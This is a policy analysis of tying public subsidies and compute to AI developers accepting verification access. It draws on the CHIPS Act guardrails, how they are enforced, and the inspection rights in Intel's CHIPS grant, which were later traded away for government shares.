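# Conditioning Subsidies and Public Compute on Verification Access to AI Developers

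## What does it mean to buy verification access with public money?

Governments support companies with grants, loans, tax credits, land and computing time, and they usually ask for something in return. A company that takes public money for a factory may have to finish it by a set date, or keep the technology it uses there out of a rival country. A duty that a recipient accepts to get such a benefit is called a funding condition. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the United States pays companies to build semiconductor factories in the country, and strict conditions known as "guardrails" limit what recipients may do in China and other countries of concern. Users of public compute, meaning computing capacity that a government owns, pays for or subsidises, accept conditions too.

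The same device might work on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies publish statements about how they trained a model, which dangers they tested it for and how well its safeguards hold, but outsiders can check little of this. A government that wanted to check more could offer a developer something it values in exchange for inspection consent, meaning that the developer agrees in advance to admit inspectors even though no law requires it to.

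### What there is to inspect

Verification access is permission for an outside body to see the sites, records, computers, models or staff it needs to check a developer's claims or its compliance with a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The paper would apply it to the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer performed, the uses of a finished model, and the amount of computing used for all of these.

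Suppose a developer states that it finished its biological-weapons tests before any employee used its new model, and that it has no larger model in training. An inspector could check the statement about the tests against dated test reports, the log of who had access to the model, and the minutes of the meeting that approved internal use. These records contain only what the company chose to write down and keep, so the inspector would also want to interview the engineers who ran the tests, preferably with some protection for those who contradict their employer. The Board lists whistleblower protection as a separate route to verification, alongside human audits, software that leaves a hard-to-falsify trail, and hardware that reports on its own use.

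Checking the claim that no larger model is in training requires different evidence. On a site visit, an inspector can count the chips in a data centre and compare its electricity use with what the developer declared, but learns little about what the machines are computing. Compute logs record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, so a large undeclared training run would be hard to hide in an accurate log. The Board thinks computing power is among the most promising things to verify because it is physical, measurable and concentrated among few suppliers, with TSMC making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It also notes that developers could avoid these checks by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

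*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect all of the model's internal activity and train it further, for instance to test whether a dangerous ability remains under the safeguards. Deeper access mainly lowers the risk of a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous ability, but it doesn't settle what the model will do once in use. The UN board judged present techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for reliable verification.

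Information and time matter as much as the depth of access, and a contract could easily omit them. Evaluators struggle to interpret their results without knowing how the developer trained and configured the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the longest evaluations in their scheme run past 20 working days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to provide "appropriate" access without defining it. A funding agreement that promised only "model access" would be similarly vague, and a firm could honour it with four days of black-box testing.

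Verification access burdens the firm, which is why a government might pay for it. A skilled evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from its word probabilities alone. An evaluator who can retrain a model, or see how its safety filters work, learns things that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and tools for probing a model without holding a copy. They are probably right about the leaks, but staff time and release delays are harder to make up for.

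### What the state has to offer

Public support comes in several forms, which differ in how long the state has something left to withhold.

| Form | What the firm gets | Once or recurring | What the state holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Cash towards a project | Usually instalments as the work advances, then nothing | A right to recover the money, if the contract has one |
| Loan guarantee | Cheaper borrowing, because the state will repay the lender if the firm cannot | The benefit runs for the life of the loan | The terms of the guarantee, until the firm repays or refinances |
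| Tax credit | A smaller tax bill | Once for an investment; yearly where the credit rewards output | Whatever tax law lets it recover |
| Equity purchase | Cash in exchange for shares | Once | A shareholder's rights, until it sells |
| Compute allocation | Time on publicly funded machines | Recurring, by project or period | The next allocation |
| Land | A site, for instance for a data centre | Once if the state sells; recurring if it leases | A landlord's rights under the lease |

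Grants are the easiest subsidies to attach conditions to, because officials negotiate them firm by firm, but they are also among the quickest to lose leverage over the recipient. The legislature writes the terms of a tax credit and any qualifying firm can claim it, so officials usually have no negotiation in which to ask for inspection. A loan guarantee protects the lender, so threatening to cancel it would punish the bank for the borrower's conduct. Public compute and leased land seem to keep their leverage longer, because a user who wants another year of computing has to ask again, and a developer can't move a data centre built on public land.

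### The bargain and its two tests

In some industries, such as American mining, the law lets inspectors enter without the company's permission. The US federal government has no comparable general power over AI developers. Its AI testing office cannot issue a subpoena, seek an injunction or compel a company to disclose anything, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The government would therefore offer a benefit, and in return the firm would give up its right to refuse entry, for a stated period and within stated limits.

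A funding condition has to get the firm to sign and to keep complying years later, once it has the money. It can easily do the first and fail badly at the second.

A firm signs when the benefit is worth more to it than the whole cost of admitting inspectors. Suppose the government grants a firm $500 million over two years in return for ten years of inspections, which cost the firm $20 million a year in staff time, delay and risk. The inspections cost $200 million in total, so the firm signs. By the end of year five, it has received and spent the whole grant, and five more years of inspections will cost it $100 million. Its remaining reason to comply is the clawback, the funder's right to recover money already paid when the recipient breaks a condition. The firm will discount that threat by the chance that the government uses it. If the firm puts the chance of losing the full $500 million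 at one in ten, its expected loss is $50 million and it does better to refuse. At three in ten, the expected loss is $150 million and it does better to keep admitting inspectors.

If the funder provides computing time worth $50 million a year instead of the grant, each year the firm compares that with the $20 million it would gain by refusing access, and it keeps complying as long as it still wants the computing time. These figures are invented, and they leave out reputation, litigation and the habit of keeping one's word, which also matter. The funder's leverage depends on how much it can credibly withhold or take back compared with what the firm gains by refusing, and both amounts can change after the agreement is signed.

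### What developers already allow for nothing

Public money would have to buy more access than governments get for free, and the US government already gets a fair amount. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) summarises the agreements as a framework for the institute to receive the companies' major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration later renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

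On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do without those limits. Testing can take place in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government. By the time of the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a Commerce spokesperson as saying that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

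Of the kinds of access above, the agreements provide model testing and some information sharing. NIST does not describe any right for the center to visit a data centre, read compute logs or interview staff, and it does not mention an end date or a penalty. The Next Web reports that the agreements are not contracts, that the companies may withdraw at any time, and that the center cannot delay or block a release.

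According to The Next Web, the companies take part because they prefer it to legislation and because the government had shown what it could do to a company it fell out with: the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the firm refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That pressure grew over the summer. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process, under the National Security Agency, for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework that came with it, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners receive it (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (Taft, *President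 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Officials finished the framework by its August deadline. It covers cyberattack abilities, and companies join by invitation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Five weeks later the White House had still not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

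Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary scheme could become something companies feel bound to follow. There were signs of this before the framework was ready. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and an earlier directive had called for Anthropic to restrict two of its models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). A government with that much informal influence may get some of what a subsidy would buy just by asking, but that influence depends on who is in office and what they care about at the time.

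Britain's experience shows how easily this sort of access can lapse. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The companies could withhold their next models without ending any agreement.

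By late 2026, the weakness in the United States was more on the government's side. The center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described an office with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had also stopped publishing its research. Its five testing agreements appear to be still in place in December 2026, but the public can no longer see their results.

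The White House has meanwhile turned to a separate set of promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In early December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor might well see records and staff that the testing center never sees, but the company chooses the auditor and can end the engagement.

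Congress could make much of this bargaining unnecessary by making evaluations compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would do so. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Until such a law takes effect, a federal inspector generally needs an AI company's consent to enter its premises.

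## What do the CHIPS Act guardrails require, and how is compliance checked?

Some of the chip makers that Congress wanted to subsidise also had factories in China, and Congress did not want American money to help the Chinese chip industry, even indirectly. The guardrails therefore bar every recipient of a CHIPS award from expanding its chip production in China and a few other countries, and from sharing sensitive chip technology with organisations tied to those countries. If a recipient does either, the government can take the award back.

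The Commerce Department set out the detailed rules in September 2023 in NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), codified at 15 CFR Part 231. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the regulation applies only to companies that hold a CHIPS agreement with the department. It binds chip makers and their suppliers and imposes no duties concerning AI models, including how developers train or test them. An AI company takes on no obligations under it by buying chips from a subsidised factory. The regulation still matters for AI because Commerce had to work out how to check, for ten years, that grant recipients kept their commitments.

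### The ban on expansion

The "expansion clawback" bars the recipient, for ten years from the date of the award, from making any "significant transaction" that materially expands chip-making capacity in a country of concern. The ban also covers the recipient's affiliated group, a tax-law term for companies joined by ownership of roughly 80% or more. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Commerce expected the rule to affect fewer than ten companies.

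Commerce first proposed to treat any transaction above $100,000 as significant. Companies replied that this is a tiny sum in chip making. The department then dropped the figure and left the threshold to each company's agreement.

The word "materially" caused more trouble. The final rule lets a company add space to an existing factory, as long as this raises capacity by no more than 5% in total over the ten years, measured from the level written into its agreement. Only growth that comes from adding physical space counts, such as a new production line or a new cleanroom, the dust-free hall in which chips are made. Commerce had planned to count new equipment as well, but companies objected that routine upgrades would then put them in breach. Commerce agreed to leave equipment out, partly because floor space stays fixed while output varies with the market, which makes an added cleanroom "substantially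 easier to monitor". As the definition is worded, a company that raises output by fitting better machines into the same hall has not expanded its factory, so Commerce has less control over output but can check for expansion from outside.

The limits are looser for "legacy" chips, meaning older designs. Logic chips, which do calculations, count as legacy if they are from the 28-nanometre generation or older, and the rule sets comparable cutoffs for memory chips. Chips with newer transistor designs never count as legacy, and neither do types that Commerce considers critical to national security, such as radiation-hardened chips.

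| Factory in a country of concern | What the recipient may do in the ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing, advanced chips | Add space that raises capacity by up to 5% |
| Existing, legacy chips | Add space that raises capacity by less than 10% |
| Existing, legacy chips, growing by 10% or more | Expand only if at least 85% of output, by value, ends up in final products used in a country of concern |
| New, legacy chips | Build only if it meets the same 85% test |
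| New, advanced chips | Nothing |

The 85% test is hard for the companies to apply because chips often pass through several distributors and manufacturers before anyone uses them. The companies asked to rely on ordinary sales and shipping records, or at least to be protected if they got the share wrong in good faith. Commerce refused both requests because it wanted to know where the chips were finally used and thought the companies could build systems to find out.

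The first version of the rule did not include the bottom row of the table. It defined material expansion only as growth at "an existing facility", which could be read as barring a recipient from extending its Chinese factory by 6% but allowing it to build a second one. NIST amended the definition in December 2023 to include the construction of any new factory. It did not have to seek public comment again, because American law exempts rules about grants and contracts from that procedure. A government can therefore fix a funding condition faster than an ordinary regulation, which would help with AI because the subject changes so quickly. The ban on expansion was still in force in June 2026, according to *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

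### The ban on sharing technology

Under the "technology clawback", a recipient may not knowingly conduct joint research or license technology with a "foreign entity of concern" while its award runs, if the work relates to technology that raises national security concerns. These entities include any company based in one of the four countries, and companies elsewhere in which those governments hold 25% or more. The sensitive technologies include chips for quantum computers, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, and many technologies that export law already controls. Commerce intended the ban to be wider than export law, so a research project that needs no export licence can still breach it.

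Commerce's draft had also set ten years for this promise, but the final version ties it to the term of the award, which can be shorter or longer. A company acts "knowingly" if it was aware of a high probability that its partner was prohibited, or if it avoided finding out. The ban exempts work on technical standards, patent licences, and research among the company's own employees or subsidiaries. A company may also continue projects that were under way when Commerce published its list of technologies, if its agreement records them.

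The statute applies this promise only to the company that signs. Commerce noticed that a corporation could have one subsidiary collect the money while another did the research, so the rule has the Secretary add terms to each agreement to cover related companies. The Secretary can choose the remedy if a related company breaks those terms, but if the recipient itself breaks the ban, the law requires recovery of the full award, and Commerce concluded that it could not offer a compromise.

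It is strange that the more rigid penalty applies to joint research, which is much harder to detect than a factory. A severe penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught, but an official who must reclaim several billion dollars over one research contract may be slow to find that a breach occurred.

### From notice to repayment

Suppose that a company accepted a $2 billion award in January 2025. Its agreement records a factory in China that makes advanced memory chips and can process a million wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a year. In early 2027, the company plans a new cleanroom there that would add 80,000 wafers a year. The company and its figures are invented, but the example uses the actual deadlines.

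The extra 80,000 wafers amount to 8%, which is over the 5% allowance, so the company must notify Commerce of the plan even if it believes an exception applies. The notice names the parties and their owners, describes the chips the factory makes now and those it would make, and gives present and planned capacity. The chief executive, the president or an equivalent officer must certify it. A false statement can be a federal crime, so that officer could be personally liable if the figures are wrong. The rule sets no minimum wait between the notice and the start of construction.

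Commerce can accept the notice, reject it or ask for more information. Once it accepts the notice, it consults the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and has 90 days to give the company an initial determination in writing. If it accepts a notice on 1 March 2027, for example, the determination is due by 30 May. If officials request more documents, the 90-day period pauses until they are satisfied with the answer. It also pauses when the government runs out of appropriated money.

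On 30 May, Commerce tells the company that the cleanroom would break the ban. The company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration and send new evidence, or the decision becomes final. The company asks on the last day, 13 June, and Commerce then has 60 days to respond. On 12 August, Commerce confirms its decision. The company must abandon the project, and by 26 September its chief executive must sign a letter certifying that it has done so.

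The Secretary can instead negotiate a "mitigation agreement", an amendment to the company's contract that reduces the risk to national security. Commerce might, for example, accept a smaller hall. The Secretary may waive some or all of the repayment if the company keeps to the amended terms, but the government can again recover everything if the company breaks them. NIST has ruled out exemptions and special licences, so a mitigation agreement is the main route to leniency.

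If the company builds the cleanroom anyway, it owes the government the full $2 billion regardless of the size of the breach, with interest from the date of the final decision. Commerce can collect the debt itself or refer the case to the Justice Department, and it can suspend further payments as soon as it makes an initial finding of a breach.

This gives the company a good reason to be honest. If it gives notice and Commerce rules against the project, it gives up the cleanroom but keeps the $2 billion, whereas building in secret would put the whole award at risk for 80,000 wafers a year. The incentive depends on the company believing that Commerce would find out and act.

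The same company could expand more at a legacy factory. If the factory could make 600,000 wafers a year, the company could add capacity for 48,000 more (8%), though it would still have to send the notice. Adding 72,000 (12%) would trigger the 85% test, and the company would have to document where people use the finished products.

The procedure for joint research is more limited. The company has no general duty to give advance notice of a project, so a review begins only when Commerce suspects a violation. The company then has three business days to answer a request for information, unless Commerce grants more time. Commerce has no deadline for its initial determination. Once Commerce makes it, the company again has 14 days to object, and Commerce must issue a final decision within 45 days of the initial determination.

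### Checking without entering

Officials can do nearly all of this work from their desks. They learn about a planned expansion from the company's notice. They can request documents, and a company must keep records of any material expansion for seven years after the transaction, though the records need only follow its usual practice. Once Commerce opens a review, the company must preserve everything related to it, including papers its affiliates hold. Competitors, employees and journalists can write to the same email address that receives the official notices, and Commerce may open a review based on what they send.

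The rule gives no one the right to enter a factory, interview its staff or measure its output. Any such right would have to come from a company's individual contract, such as Intel's.

Commerce thought this would be enough. In the analysis published with the rule, NIST argued that an expansion was unlikely to go unnoticed, because a new chip factory needs expensive equipment and several years to bring into operation, and the trade press follows such investments closely. NIST assumed at most ten notices a year. Four officials would each spend 20 hours on every notice, at $137 an hour, which comes to about $110,000 a year for a programme with $39 billion to spend. The estimate leaves out monitoring and enforcement costs. Commerce did not know how much enforcement would cost, but expected to need it rarely.

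The argument is convincing for a new factory but weaker for the percentages that most of the rule depends on. A journalist can photograph a new hall but can't tell from the photograph whether it adds 4% to capacity or 8%, and nobody outside the company can easily tell where its chips end up. For those figures, Commerce depends on the company's records and on the officer who certified them. It does have a baseline, because each agreement records the capacity of the company's existing factories in the countries of concern, based on the department's own assessment of past measurements. Commerce gets those figures before it pays the company anything, when it is easiest to insist on them.

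A condition on AI developers could borrow several of these measures. An agreement could list a developer's data centres and largest models at signing, require notice before a training run above a certain size, and have the chief executive certify both the list and the notices. The threat of prosecution for a false statement would be useful even without inspectors. Outsiders can also watch a data centre being built, as they can a chip factory.

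Most of what a government wants to know about a frontier developer is closer to joint research, which doesn't produce a new building that outsiders can see. The trade press will not notice that a company ran its biological-weapons tests late. An official with the powers in Part 231 could request the test reports, but would have to rely on the company's assurance that they were complete.

### The tax credit's version

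Chip makers can also claim a tax credit for building in the United States, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment. A similar ban on expansion applies to companies that claim the credit, even without a contract. Under the U.S. Code, a company that makes a prohibited transaction within ten years of putting the subsidised property into service pays extra tax equal to 100% of the credit. The Treasury Department (2024) issued the final regulations on this "recapture" in October 2024. A company can avoid the tax by withdrawing from the transaction within 45 days of a notice from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to PwC's *Final regulations are issued on Section 48D credit*.

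The credit can put more money at stake than the grant. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of the $37 billion it expected to invest in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). If all of that investment qualified at today's rate, the credit would be worth about $13 billion, nearly three times the grant. The credit's ban on expansion also starts later, so a company that received a grant in 2024 and opened its factory in 2028 would be free of the grant's ban in 2034 and the credit's in 2038. Companies asked Commerce to align the two periods, and the department answered that Congress had fixed the grant period.

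Recapture gives the tax authorities no new right to visit a factory abroad. Since officials don't negotiate the credit firm by firm, Congress would have to write an inspection condition into the statute, where it would bind every claimant, including companies wealthy enough not to apply for a grant. But companies can avoid the condition by not claiming the credit, and the supply of new claimants can run out, because the chip credit is open only to projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026. After that, the government will be enforcing promises from companies that have already built.

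### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, Commerce is not publicly known to have recovered money or ordered a company to abandon a project under either guardrail. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that it had not identified any awards for chip factories that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. No recapture of the tax credit over a foreign expansion has become public either.

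In 2023 Commerce predicted that few recipients, if any, would break the rules, because of the money at stake and the harm to their reputations. The lack of public cases fits that prediction, but it would also fit undetected breaches. The rule does not require Commerce to publish its decisions, so a company could have given notice, received a refusal and dropped its plan without anyone outside hearing of it. It is also early, since Commerce announced its first final award in September 2024 and the expansion ban on that award lasts until 2034.

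Commerce negotiated amendments to its agreements with 14 recipients between January 2025 and April 2026, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The changes covered matters such as construction schedules, childcare for workers and shares for the government. Separately from the guardrails, each agreement sets a date by which the company must finish its project or risk having to repay its funding. Commerce postponed that date for one company, whose two projects will now finish two years late. Because the parties can agree to postpone the date, the threat of repayment is weaker than its wording suggests, though it would make little sense to bankrupt a factory over a delay that suits both sides.

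The government has taken money back before. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit it had chosen to run a national chip research centre, saying that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. It reclaimed most of what it had paid, apart from $64.1 million that had gone to third parties for costs such as leases. Natcast dismissed all its employees and closed the next month. Natcast had no other business and had broken no guardrail, so the case is weak evidence of how Commerce would treat a large manufacturer whose factories it wants finished.

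By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion in direct funding, leaving about $18 billion that it could suspend after an initial finding, without suing anyone. As companies finish their factories and collect the rest, Commerce will lose this easier option and have to rely on demanding repayment.

It is unclear whether Commerce's staff would detect a breach. GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025) compared five federal programmes with nine requirements and good practices for overseeing awards and preventing fraud, and the CHIPS fund was among the four that fell short. According to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*, Commerce had relied mainly on risk documents drawn up before it made the awards, and lacked documented procedures for monitoring them afterwards. The audit covered fraud, and a company can break the guardrails without committing fraud.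 But enforcing the guardrails requires staff to keep reading notices and following up tips into the 2030s, and an office that had not written down how it monitors its awards is poorly prepared for that.

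## What inspection rights did Intel's CHIPS agreement contain, and what became of them?

Intel's contract gave federal inspectors a right of entry, which the guardrail rules lack. Intel agreed to this in November 2024 in return for up to $7.865 billion, and it could have lost the grant for a serious refusal. Nine months later, while Commerce still owed Intel most of the money, it gave up the right in a deal in which the government received almost a tenth of the company.

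### Who could come in, and what for

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), the contract that set the terms of its CHIPS grant, covered factories in four states. It provided up to $3.94 billion for Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio and $500 million for New Mexico, plus $65 million for workforce programmes. Commerce paid the factory money in instalments, each after Intel had reached a milestone and submitted invoices for its spending.

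Section 7.3.1 gave inspection rights to Commerce's staff, the department's inspector general (its internal watchdog), the Comptroller General (who heads the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) and the department's consultants. Commerce had already hired Arup to advise on construction, TechInsights on technology and Alvarez & Marsal on finance. Outside consultants had to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could see Intel's books.

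All of them could "visit, audit and inspect" the subsidised projects and any other Intel property, if the visit related to a project. They could check whether Intel had reached a payment milestone or was nearing one. They could also visit for any audit or investigation of a project, or of an Intel company's part in it, which is a broad category. An official who suspected that Intel had charged the grant for equipment used elsewhere could have gone to look at it.

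Inspectors had to give reasonable notice, come during business hours and accept Intel's reasonable security restrictions. Intel had to hand over records related to a project, carry out a full audit to government standards if officials asked for one, and help with congressional inquiries and reviews of its compliance with the guardrails. The clause gave inspectors no express right to interview employees, though Intel had to cooperate reasonably with monitoring. Elsewhere in the contract, Intel promised to tell staff in writing that the law protected whistleblowers.

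Intel never had to disclose "competitively sensitive information", such as its manufacturing recipes, or trade secrets unrelated to a project's performance. This exemption only slightly limits an inspector of chip factories, who can check whether a production line is running and compare the machines on the floor with the invoices without learning the recipes. The same exemption in an AI developer's contract would severely limit inspection, because inspectors often need to see the training method and the design of the safeguards, and the developer could call nearly all of this competitively sensitive.

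### What a refusal would have cost

The contract put a material breach of Commerce's auditing rights on a short list of "fundamental" defaults, alongside bankruptcy, abandoning a factory and making false statements. For any of these, Commerce could demand back all or part of the direct funding it had paid. If the breach concerned one project, Commerce could reclaim only that project's money. A refusal did not count as a default if it did no serious harm and Intel corrected it within 30 days.

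Commerce could also ask a court to order Intel to let the inspectors in (section 9.5). This is arguably a more useful remedy than taking the money back, because a rich enough company may be willing to repay the money to avoid inspection. Intel agreed in advance not to argue that money would be an adequate substitute for access, and Commerce did not have to prove a loss or post a bond. However, the agreement tied Intel's promise to "Section 8.4(a)", which does not exist. The drafters presumably meant 9.5(a), but Intel's lawyers might have tried to exploit the error.

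Neither remedy was quick, because either side could refer a disagreement to a formal dispute procedure, and after that neither could go to court for 180 days unless both agreed to go sooner. Most of Commerce's other remedies also stopped during the dispute, and it could keep withholding payments only if the breach went beyond a single project. A six-month wait is tolerable for inspecting a factory, which will still be there, but an AI developer can train and release a new model in that time.

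Section 10.10 of the contract also capped Intel's total liability at the money it had received, except for fraud and certain third-party claims. Intel had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, so if it had refused inspection at that point without committing fraud, it would have risked at most that amount and whatever Commerce had yet to pay. At worst, Intel would have ended up roughly where it would have been without the grant.

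### How long the right would have lasted

Commerce made Intel's inspection duties last as long as its duty to share profits, a period Intel called the "Upside Sharing Term". If a subsidised factory in Arizona, Ohio or New Mexico did much better than expected, Intel had to pay the government a percentage of the extra cash, up to 75% of what Commerce had paid towards that factory. For each project, the term could last until the end of the ninth financial year after the year in which the factory earned back its costs, or end earlier if Intel had paid everything it owed.

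If the Ohio factory had broken even in 2036, inspectors could have kept visiting until the end of 2045, eleven years after the ban on expansion in China expired. A later break-even date would have kept the factory open to inspectors for longer. Tying access to the break-even date makes sense for an investor who wants to check the accounts, but it has little to do with national security. It also left unclear how long inspectors could have visited Oregon, because Intel owed no share of profits from there and the definition of the period leaves Oregon out.

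Section 9.8 is the most interesting term for anyone who wants access to outlast a subsidy. Intel could settle a serious default by repaying the money for the project concerned and giving up the rest of that project's award, provided it had not broken the rules on purpose to get out of the deal. Repayment freed Intel from most of its duties on that project, but not from inspection or reporting to Commerce. Even if Intel had repaid the grant for every project, it would still have had to obey the rest of the agreement.

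By then the court order would have been nearly the only sanction left, because Intel's liability was capped at the amount it had received, which it would already have returned.

This arrangement had two weaknesses. First, a separate clause lists the terms that survive the end of the whole agreement, and the list includes the ban on expansion but not inspection. If Commerce had punished a default by terminating the agreement, as it was entitled to do, it would probably have lost its inspection rights too. Its lawyers could have argued that the surviving guardrails needed inspection to work, because the list also covers terms "required to give effect" to the others, but that is a weak basis for entering a factory.

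The second and much larger gap was section 10.5, which let Intel and Commerce change any term by signing a written amendment and let Commerce waive the inspection duties on its own. Giving up inspection did not require notice to Congress, although postponing the deadline for finishing a factory did. The contract gave rights only to the two parties, so GAO could not use it to object, even though the inspection clause named GAO's head as an inspector.

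### Commerce trades the right for shares

On 22 August 2025 Commerce and Intel agreed to turn the rest of the company's grants into a share purchase. Commerce would immediately pay the $5.695 billion that remained under the funding agreement, and a further $3.17 billion over time under Secure Enclave, a separate CHIPS programme linked to chips for the Defense Department. The government would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel, at an average price of $20.47, and the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

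According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator, the Commerce Department agreed to treat Intel's duties under the funding agreement as discharged "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law". The department also promised to vote its shares as Intel's board recommended, with limited exceptions.

Five days later, Commerce and Intel signed the amendment that put this into effect, which Intel published in a second filing, its *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August. The amendment deleted the three articles that contained Intel's duties, its prohibitions and the penalties for default, with five exceptions that did not include inspection. It also deleted the annex on regular reporting and shortened the Upside Sharing Term, so the inspection duties would have expired at about the time of the payment even if the amendment had kept them.

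| Subject | November 2024 | After 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection visits and access to records | Up to nine years after a factory broke even | Gone |
| Regular reports to Commerce | Required | Gone |
| Share of profits | Up to 75% of the money paid for a project, except in Oregon | Gone |
| Condition for payment | Proof that Intel had reached a milestone | A certificate that Intel had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs |
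| Deadline for finishing factories | Repayment possible if Intel was late | Kept, with a new meaning of "finished" |
| Ban on Intel becoming a "foreign entity of concern" | Until five years after completion | Kept, for a period that has ended |
| Ban on joint research with such entities | Until five years after completion | Kept, for a period that may have ended |
| Limits on how Intel uses the grant | In force | In force |
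| Ban on expansion in countries of concern | Until November 2034 | Until November 2034 |

Intel had not refused an inspection or threatened to return the money. The amendment's opening recitals describe the new terms as "partial consideration" for the government's shares, meaning that Commerce obtained its stake partly by releasing Intel from its duties. Commerce gave up its access when its bargaining position was about as strong as it would ever be, because it had yet to pay 72% of the grant.

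The decision can reasonably be defended. Once the milestones and profit-sharing were gone, officials no longer needed to visit sites to confirm progress or check the sums Intel owed. As a shareholder, the government gains from Intel's success without auditing each factory's cash flow. Intel also wanted capital it could count on, which was difficult if the government might later ask for it back.

But there were still reasons to inspect. The ban on expansion has years to run, and Intel had just certified $7.865 billion of spending that might warrant an audit. Commerce could have kept the right to investigate and dropped the rest. It seems to have treated inspection as a grant formality that was no longer necessary once the grant became an investment.

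### Duties that survive mainly on paper

The five exceptions seem to preserve a respectable part of the old contract. Intel must still spend the grant only on eligible costs, avoid becoming a foreign entity of concern, finish its projects on time, obey the guardrails and keep its promises to workers and local communities. Commerce keeps the related remedies for breaches, including repayment.

The new definitions take away much of this. Under the original contract, a project was complete when Intel had met its milestones to Commerce's satisfaction. Under the amended one, every project is complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion, the amount of the maximum award, on eligible costs across all projects combined. The two sides also agreed to count spending from February 2023 instead of February 2024. Before Intel could collect the last payment, one of its officers had to certify that the company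 had already spent the $7.865 billion. So all the projects counted as complete by the time the money arrived, whether or not a given factory had made any chips.

Changing the deadline for each project would have required notice to Congress, but Commerce and Intel kept the deadlines and changed what Intel had to do by then. The penalty for late completion remains in the contract but no longer applies to anything.

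The same definition shortens other promises. Intel's duties on foreign ownership and on workers last for the "Period of Performance", which used to run for five years after completion and now ends at completion. On a plain reading, they lapsed as soon as Intel met the spending test. The original contract also ends the ban on joint research with foreign entities of concern on the last day of that period, and the amendment does not change this, yet Intel told investors that the ban still applies. The CHIPS Act itself imposes the ban for the term of the award, so Commerce could argue that the ban continues under the statute, but the outcome is uncertain without a court ruling.

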